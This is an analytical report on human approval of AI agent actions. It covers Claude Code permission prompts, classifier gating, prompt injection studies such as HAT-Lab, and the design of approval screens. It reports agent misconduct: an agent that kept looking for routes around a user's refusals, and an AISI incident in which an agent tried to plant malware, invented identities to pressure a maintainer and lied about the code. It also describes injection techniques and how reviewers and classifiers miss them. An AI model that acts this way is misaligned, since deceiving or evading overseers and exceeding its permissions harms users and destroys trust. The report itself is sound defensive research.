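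Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials counted, and civilians did so in 9.0%, but those trials included ones in which the advice was correct. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, don't overlap.

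Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Many of these apparent rejections seem to come from people who already had the right answer and kept it, so the figure probably doesn't measure distrust. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 of them for the cadets. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 520 trials with AI advice in total, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half. Because the trials seem to include ones in which the AI and the cadet agreed, the 8.3% probably underestimates how often cadets gave up a correct answer when wrong advice contradicted it. Some had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change.

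The gap between cadets and civilians is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%, close to chance on a two-answer question. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about West Point students seems to have helped, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it was their training.

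The test was also easier than reviewing an agent's requests in two ways. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approval prompt starts with the agent's proposal. And the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a useful agent is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

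Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration, and in ordinary use it would be sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. But in a prompt injection, a malicious request comes from an agent with a genuinely good record, so the officer's justified confidence in the agent helps the attacker.

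### When an adversary chooses the case

The failures in Iraq were accidental. The Tornado shootdown required a failed transponder, a Patriot battery with poor communications and a descent that happened to match a missile's profile, all in the same minute. An adversary can wait for such a combination or create one. In the headquarters example, the enemy could time the false infection report to arrive during a real intrusion, when the officer has just approved a dozen correct isolations and the air-defense crew isn't answering the phone.

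An average error rate can therefore understate the danger. Suppose an officer wrongly approves 2% of bad requests in nine out of ten kinds of situation, and 60% in the tenth. If bad requests were spread evenly across all ten kinds, she would approve about 8% of them, roughly the cadets' rate. An attacker who knew her weakness could send requests only in the tenth kind of situation and succeed 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the two rates will differ whenever a reviewer's weaknesses are uneven and the enemy can find them.

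The Tornado case is the closest to an attack that plants a false premise. The crew knew the rules and applied them to a false classification, and their station lacked the information that could have corrected them. Delay would probably have exposed the error because the Tornado kept flying like an aircraft. Delay might not expose forged log entries, because the enemy can keep adding consistent ones, so the duty officer could not rely on delay alone.

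Other differences favor the officer. Her own life is usually not in immediate danger, and she can reconnect a server she isolated by mistake. An outside attacker may also know little about her workload or habits. Attacks on a confirmation gate could therefore succeed less often than the Patriot cases suggest, if the officer's unit gives her time to check and doesn't punish her for taking it.

Changing the system after an attack may be hard. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that vulnerability to adversaries is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The standby rule in Iraq illustrates this, because commanders had to improvise a human check outside the software, which had no suitable place for one.

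### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defense and requiring its own specific approval for every engagement. Patriot crews did not launch again during the campaign. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that approval, so the rule took Patriot out of the fight, as Hawley puts it. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A headquarters that responded to a prompt injection by sending every isolation request to a distant commander would also trade speed for control, and the delay would help real intruders.

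The Army's later changes were more useful. The Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and added oversight to engagement decisions. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training, and they now teach operators to question the system to confirm or refute a classification. The Defense Science Board had also wanted software and display changes to give operators more control.

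In 2017, Hawley thought the Army still needed to improve its training substantially. It had not made the courses much longer, and it moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the doctrine on human control. He recommends hands-on practice with "tough cases", so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

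Hawley reports that even with the revised training, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the test plan and operators faced situations they had not seen before. An enemy who plants instructions for an agent will look for such situations. So officers who supervise agents would need exercises in which a hostile team invents new attacks, watches which ones the officers approve, and adapts.

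## Permission prompts in coding agents tested on 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, runs on a programmer's own computer. In manual mode it stops for approval before most commands, so one person can face dozens of small decisions in a long session. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people were each shown one planted dangerous command among such prompts. About 86% of them approved it. This appears to be the largest public test of human approval as a safeguard on an AI agent, and probably the most direct.

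### What the prompt shows

Claude Code does much of its work through the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. A shell command can run a test, delete a directory or copy a file to a stranger's server. Anthropic's documentation shows the permission prompt for a harmless command, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse it.

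The permission prompt shows the command that will run, which is one condition for effective human confirmation. But the agent writes the description above the command, and a hurried user may read only the description.

Claude Code runs commands that it recognizes as read-only, such as listing a directory, without showing a permission prompt. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the software usually saves a rule that skips the prompt in later sessions in the same project too.

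In plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan before it edits anything. The user approves the plan or tells the agent what to change.

Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The company published the experiment to justify the change.

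### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

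Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. With this many testers, the human catch rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like habituation, but each tester met only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the organizers chose when to plant the command. If they planted it after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

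The 17% is arguably more worrying than the 5%, because habituation during a session may explain the fall between them but not why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. Either way, a headquarters couldn't count on making its reviewers reliable just by cutting requests to ten per shift.

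Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, they were barely more likely to refuse an openly dangerous command late in a session than a harmless one.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The August article doesn't state how many different commands the organizers used or who wrote them. If they used only a handful, the classifier's 89% comes from far fewer than 1,053 distinct cases. The classifier also targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a person asked to invent a dangerous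 command would probably think of the same kinds of actions.

The setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This is reasonable, since a destructive command on a practice machine harms nobody. A duty officer has more reason to read the request if they will have to restore the server and explain the outage.

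Other features of the experiment made the command easier to catch than a real attack. It was openly dangerous and had no cover story, whereas a hijacked agent can lie to the reviewer about why it needs something. There was also no enemy choosing when the command would appear. Because the differences between the experiment and a real attack have opposite effects, 13.6% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for military reviewers. The experiment is still strong evidence that showing people a dangerous command is not enough to make most of them refuse it.

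Some evidence from outside Anthropic is consistent with this. Salerno and colleagues summarize an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules that users wrote in advance. The users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Participants mostly chose "ask" in their rules, which left the decision to a person at runtime.

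### Routine approvals and standing rules

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates show that users get little practice at refusing, but they don't measure vigilance, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

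Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether those are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent do almost anything, including delete files or send them elsewhere.

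A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

An injected action that matches such a rule never reaches the reviewer. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user returns to manual approval.

The same shift could happen at a headquarters. An officer who has approved forty isolations of ordinary workstations will want a rule that approves the next forty automatically. That rule would be only as reliable as the inventory that lists which machines are workstations, and an enemy who can alter the inventory could bypass the officer's review.

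### Plans and single steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which is plausible. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, so the user can compare it with her own intentions. A single command often makes sense only to someone who knows the shell and remembers what the agent was doing.

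However, many of the rejected plans were probably harmless. A user may send a plan back because she wants a different design or forgot to mention something, and asking for a new draft takes little effort. Anthropic doesn't report testing how many people would reject a planted harmful plan. The 39% therefore can't be compared with the 13.6%, and it doesn't show that reviewing plans catches attacks.

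Plan review also comes too early for some injections, because the agent may read the planted text only after the user has approved the plan. An approved plan would still help if software checked later steps against it. Suppose the duty officer approves a plan to contain an intrusion in the supply office by isolating up to six workstations there. A later request to isolate the air-defense server would fall outside the plan, and the software could flag it without having to determine whether the server is infected. The officer would then judge one flagged exception instead of the latest in a run of similar requests. This check wouldn't help if the forged log entries had already misled the agent when it drafted the plan.

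Claude Code has a partial version of this. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload the changes, the classifier blocks such actions until the user lifts the restriction. Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so it recommends a fixed deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

### When practitioners look closely

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so they were probably less careful than they reported.

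About 77% of respondents said they take more care when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. Trust and deadlines make people less careful. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

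These habits are sensible, but taking extra care over deletions only helps if the person notices that a command deletes something. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that was shown to them. For isolation requests, the software could automatically mark any machine on the protected list and show what depends on it. An enemy could still avoid the marking with a cumulative violation.

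A refusal may not stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Looking for alternatives is useful in legitimate work, but a hijacked agent could do the same to find an action that the reviewer will accept, or one that needs no approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, and making clear in prompts whether an action can be undone.

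### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could bias the classifier toward approval, and the files, web pages and other results the agent has read, which would include any text from an attacker. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with step-by-step reasoning reviews only what the first one flags. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

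In the headquarters, a classifier of this design could stop an agent from isolating a server that no officer had named, but it couldn't distinguish a real infection from a forged one because the logs would be withheld from it.

In the earlier report, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 17% represents only about nine cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

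The August article also describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the stronger version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

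Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

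This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and a gap could appear just because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode. The article includes no check of the model's grades against human judgment.

Independent researchers found a far higher miss rate on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as canceling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%), partly because the classifier doesn't review ordinary edits to files inside a project. Of the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe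 ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested an early version, with a single model running the agent, and did not test injection. Military networks do contain targets this easy to confuse, though, such as two servers whose names differ by one digit. People might also do badly on such cases, but the study did not include human reviewers.

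### Injection tests without a human reviewer

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test automated gates against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that could lead to stolen data or passwords, or to financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with an automated reviewer, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

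The perfect score is weak evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that figure covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex results are better evidence about automated review. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

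Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ajar* why a low attack success rate can hide a weak gate. If the model ignores an injection, it never proposes the harmful action, so the gate isn't tested. If a later injection does hijack the model, the gate might allow the harmful action. They therefore present defenses directly with actions that a task doesn't need, such as a payment to an attacker's account, and record which ones each defense would allow. The five defenses they tested, including Claude Code's auto mode, differed widely in which actions they allowed, and these differences could not be predicted from attack success or completed work.

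Zero successes also does not rule out some risk. Ten runs of one scenario tend to resemble one another, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. Even if Trajectory Labs had drawn its 72 scenarios at random from all those an attacker might use, zero successes would be compatible with about 4% of all such scenarios being vulnerable. In fact, the attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, whereas a determined enemy would optimize against the one in use.

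The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and asks for independent confirmation of the injection results. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed the security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an injection that got past auto mode 80% of the time.

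None of these injection tests included a human reviewer. Anthropic's claim that auto mode beats ordinary manual review is based on the swapped-command experiment and the session comparison, and neither measured how many injected actions people catch.

### Keeping a person for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that an organization depends on. Its documentation describes auto mode as no replacement for review of sensitive operations. This advice is consistent with the 13.6% human catch rate Anthropic reported, because the experiment measured people answering a stream of routine prompts, not people who set out to examine one important change.

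Claude Code lets users combine the two by leaving routine actions to the classifier and writing "ask" rules that still force a prompt for particular commands. A headquarters could likewise let software approve the isolation of ordinary workstations but require an officer to decide whether to isolate anything that carries air-defense data.

It is still unclear whether the officer would then catch a bad request. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, but they had no reason to think any particular prompt mattered. A fairer test of Anthropic's advice would give reviewers only a few prompts, tell them each one concerns a critical system, and give them time to check.

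## How 303 people fared with a compromised agent

Anthropic's testers faced a visibly dangerous command, but a hijacked agent can also give its user finished work that looks right. In 2026, researchers studied that situation with a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). They had 303 people each do three tasks with compromised agents. When warned only by a notice at the start, people detected something odd 8.6% of the time and correctly explained it 2.7% of the time.

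### Nine tasks and nine attacks

The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. About 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and half used AI every day. A session took about 40 minutes, including surveys.

In five of the nine scenarios, the attack corrupted what the agent perceived by hiding instructions in a job advertisement, a résumé, a medical questionnaire, a code sample or a web page. Three attacks targeted the agent's memory. A poisoned developer guide led one agent to recommend a malicious software package, an email led another to send personal data to the attacker and delete the evidence, and a third agent carried a user's health details into a flight booking. The ninth attack targeted the agent's actions by altering the description of a ride-booking tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare.

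The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In trial runs, the attacks worked on it 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant faced a successful attack. Newer models resist more attacks, but that doesn't show what people notice once an attack has worked, which is what the study examined.

In the medical scenario, the participant asks the agent to write a report from a PDF of a patient's PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. A hidden instruction in the PDF changes how the agent calculates the total, so it returns a complete report with a dangerously high score for a patient who isn't severely depressed. Nothing crashes and no file is missing, so to catch the error the participant would have to go back to the questionnaire and add up nine numbers, each between 0 and 3. Participants noticed something wrong in 7.3% of these tasks.

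Participants rated this attack the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5. The researchers conclude that people recognize a risky task but don't act more safely. However, their sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation before asking for the rating, so people may have found the attack alarming only in hindsight.

### What counted as noticing

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The 8.6% who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as perceiving the attack. They then described what had seemed wrong, and only 2.7% of all participants, about a third of this group, described the attack correctly.

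The paper presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. Across all the warning groups, the paper gives a rate of 14.1% but also reports that 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, perceived an attack. Both figures can be correct if 14.1% is a share of tasks, since each person had three chances to notice something.

Participants didn't have to approve or refuse an action, so neither figure is a catch rate. A duty officer who feels unsure about an isolation request may still approve it, but she doesn't need to understand an attack to stop it. The 8.6% figure is more relevant if she can put a request on hold because something looks odd, while 2.7% may be closer if she has to justify each refusal.

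Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would suspect an uncompromised agent. Some people who answered "unsure" might have given the same answer if there had been no attack.

### Why delegated work gets less scrutiny

People have a reason to ask whether a phishing email is safe, because it arrives uninvited and often from a stranger. When they have asked an agent for something, they naturally check whether the task is done. The false medical report passes that check because it is the report the participant requested. One IT professional explained, "I didn't notice any risk alerts as I was more focused on solving problems." A student checked the first few items and trusted the rest once those matched, so an attacker could hide the change further down.

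A separate experiment on programmers supports this explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified the defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but when those checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Many had reviewed the work using generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

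Those defects weren't attacks, but an attacker would also want the agent's work to pass the usual checks. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. A competent attack gives the user no such warning. The duty officer will probably check that an isolation request responds to the alarm on her screen, and a request built on forged logs will pass that check.

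The HAT-Lab tutorial may have made participants less suspicious, because it encouraged a natural, task-oriented mindset to keep them from guessing the study's purpose. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the study doesn't show how much it would help to tell officers to expect deception.

### Experts and skeptics

The researchers also compared three warnings. One group saw a single notice at the start, similar to a cookie banner. The second saw a small icon and warning with every reply from the agent. In the third, a dialog box appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before they could continue working. The table gives the share who noticed something unusual.

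| Warning | IT and technical professionals | Other participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts work | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

The professionals did slightly worse in every group, which the researchers call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and trust the process behind it. In the scenario with the malicious software package, none of the professionals who saw only the opening notice perceived the attack, compared with 8.1% of other participants.

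The paradox may not be real, because the gaps in the table are only three or four points and could be chance even if the groups are pooled. The "professionals" also seem to be everyone with a technical job, whatever the task, and a programmer has no special expertise in depression questionnaires or taxi fares. Education gives somewhat better evidence, since people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for everyone else, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. The safest conclusion is that technical knowledge gave no visible protection, so a headquarters shouldn't assume that a good network engineer will notice a hijacked agent.

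Bad experiences with AI systems seem to have helped more. Of the people who perceived an attack, 81% had previously had trouble with an AI system, compared with 65% of those who perceived none. People who said they relied on their own judgment when evaluating the agent's work noticed something 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for all participants.

The largest differences are harder to interpret. People who found the output inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24.3% of attacks, and those who found it consistent noticed 6.9%. The researchers treat this as evidence that a questioning attitude protects people. But anyone who notices a strange detail will then rate the output as less consistent, so noticing the attack may have caused the low rating.

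Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, but they did no better than the rest. Participants' confidence made no measurable difference either. A commander therefore can't choose reviewers by asking officers how careful they are.

### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that reassure

Both stronger warnings, the reminder and the alert, more than doubled the share of attacks people noticed, to 20% and 25% respectively. The difference between the two is too small to show which works better for noticing. But the alert raised correct identification to 17.2%, from 2.7% with the opening notice. The opening notice was so easy to ignore that only 24% of the people shown it later confirmed seeing it.

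The paper's methods section describes three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people each, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If something other than chance decided who was in the smaller groups, part of the improvement in these comparisons could be due to differences between the groups' members.

The alert's effect also varied a lot by task. It raised the share of people who noticed something from 9.8% to 50% for web searches with invented citations, and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters with a strange spelling. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the altered taxi fares, and from 9.3% to 15% for the hijacked mail agent. The alert group had about 20 people per task, so 40% means roughly eight people, and the exact figures are unreliable.

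The researchers attribute the pattern to the effort that verification takes. A participant can look up a citation or reread a letter in moments. To detect the altered fare, she would need a price from a source other than the agent, and in the mail scenario the agent had deleted both the attacker's email and its own reply. In the headquarters, an officer who saw the alert "possible injected text" would have to investigate without knowing where to start. A redesigned approval screen could show her the suspicious log line, which would help against a hidden instruction but not against a planted premise.

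Even with the interrupting alert, people noticed nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. The alert also depends on software that recognizes suspicious output, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's classifier tests suggest that a careful attacker could often avoid triggering it.

Some warnings seem to have raised trust in the agent. Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported a larger increase in trust. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed something (3.96). They apparently took the warning as a sign that the system was carefully built. A "screened for prompt injection" label on an isolation request could have the same effect on an officer, and the attacks that carried the label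 would be the ones the screening had missed.

The researchers recommend training people with simulated attacks, because more than 90% of those who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. This is reasonable, and it resembles the practice with tough cases that Hawley wants for Patriot crews. But the participants stated this intention minutes after learning that someone had deceived them, and nobody tested them again.

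Other differences between these volunteers and a duty officer could make the officer do better or worse. The volunteers had no training against deception, and nothing bad would happen if they failed, so an officer might do better. But they also faced no deadline. Participants who felt stressed noticed about as many attacks as those who didn't, but this is weak evidence of how an officer would do with thirty requests waiting. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an enemy could study what the officer overlooks.

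### The student who checked the code

People have also stopped an agent that was trying to deceive them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber exercise with open internet access and the model developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to press the project's maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

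AISI credits human review and mentions a member of the public who examined the code in an isolated environment. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He posted a public warning that the proposed change contained hidden malware. The agent denied it, and a second false identity, posing as an engineer, supported the denial.

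Demir said these replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He then ran the code in his own sandbox and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer agreed and closed the request for security reasons.

Demir could run the code, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on the requester's account. Many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to produce such evidence. Demir also had no reason to trust the person proposing the change. In an open-source project, an unknown contributor has to persuade the maintainer, and a proposal can wait for days without harming anyone. The HAT-Lab participants, by contrast, were judging work from an assistant they had been told to use.

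The maintainer owned the project and would have had to answer to its users for any malware in it. But Demir also interrupted the review with a warning that identified a specific fault and gave the maintainer something to check, much like the alerts that worked best in HAT-Lab. It is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning, so the case is better evidence for having a second reviewer than for relying on one person's vigilance.

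It is also only one case. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and has found no resulting harm, so this failed attempt wasn't simply a lucky exception among many hidden successes. But the agents made few serious attempts, and AISI writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

A headquarters could reproduce some of Demir's advantages by giving the duty officer the original log entries, letting her leave a request pending under a temporary restriction, and assigning a colleague to look for reasons to refuse. The colleague would have to work from separate evidence. The agent's second identity claimed to have reviewed the code independently, and another AI agent misled by the same poisoned log could give the officer equally worthless agreement.

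The software should also keep the first version of every request. SC Media reports that after Demir's warning, the agent altered the malicious code and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. A reviewer who saw only the altered version could have concluded that Demir was wrong.

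## Four approval screens compared

The student who exposed the Mythos 5 agent's malware could run the code himself, but most reviewers have only what the approval prompt shows them. A better prompt might therefore help them catch more harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues tested this by showing people harmful and legitimate requests on four different screens. Participants who saw the plainest screen approved 55.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the most carefully designed one, the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

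### One request on four screens

The study's invoice example, described earlier, shows how the screens differ. The agent is allowed to send the auditor only summary totals, but after reading a planted vendor note, it asks to send report.csv, a file of raw invoice rows.

A conventional prompt briefly describes the action, such as sending the report to the auditor. The user was expecting a request like this, so nothing looks wrong.

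A more detailed prompt adds the exact tool, file and recipient. All three are accurate and permitted, so the reviewer still has no reason to refuse. These details would expose a local violation, such as an unapproved recipient, but they don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 field reports and found 31 in which approval prompts showed commands rather than their effects on the user's files. One command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

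The third design, a chronological log, adds the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent has done. One entry records that the agent selected raw invoice rows. The evidence is now on the screen, but the reviewer has to notice that entry, work out that the rows ended up in report.csv, and remember that the user allowed only totals.

The ledger arranges the same facts differently. It quotes the restriction and shows the exact transfer. Just above the decision buttons, it states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement. The ledger doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

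### Results from 960 decisions

Eighty unpaid volunteers from social media communities took part, with 20 assigned to each screen. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, in tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means more demanding work.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload |
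|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Prompt with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came with more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 points between the conventional prompt and the chronological log, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were organized in the ledger. The paper gives no margin of error for the larger drop. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 10 to 35 points. Each person made several decisions, so the interval should be somewhat wider, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

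However, neither of the two shorter prompts showed the user's original restriction. Someone who wrote it an hour earlier might remember it, so displaying it could help less in ordinary use. A duty officer enforcing a standing order that someone else wrote is more like the study's participants.

The benefit of organizing the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. That implies roughly a 90% chance that the ledger helps at all, which is a good reason to try it but not proof that it works. Reliably detecting an eight-point difference would take about four times as many people per screen. The researchers did not preregister their analysis (publish the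 plan before collecting data) or state whether they assigned people to screens at random.

Reviewers also wrongly refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% with the ledger compared with 8.3% with the conventional prompt. This greater caution probably explains only part of the rise in the catch rate from 45% to 76%. Under a standard statistical model of such judgments, it would have raised the catch rate to only about 57%, so reviewers also seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

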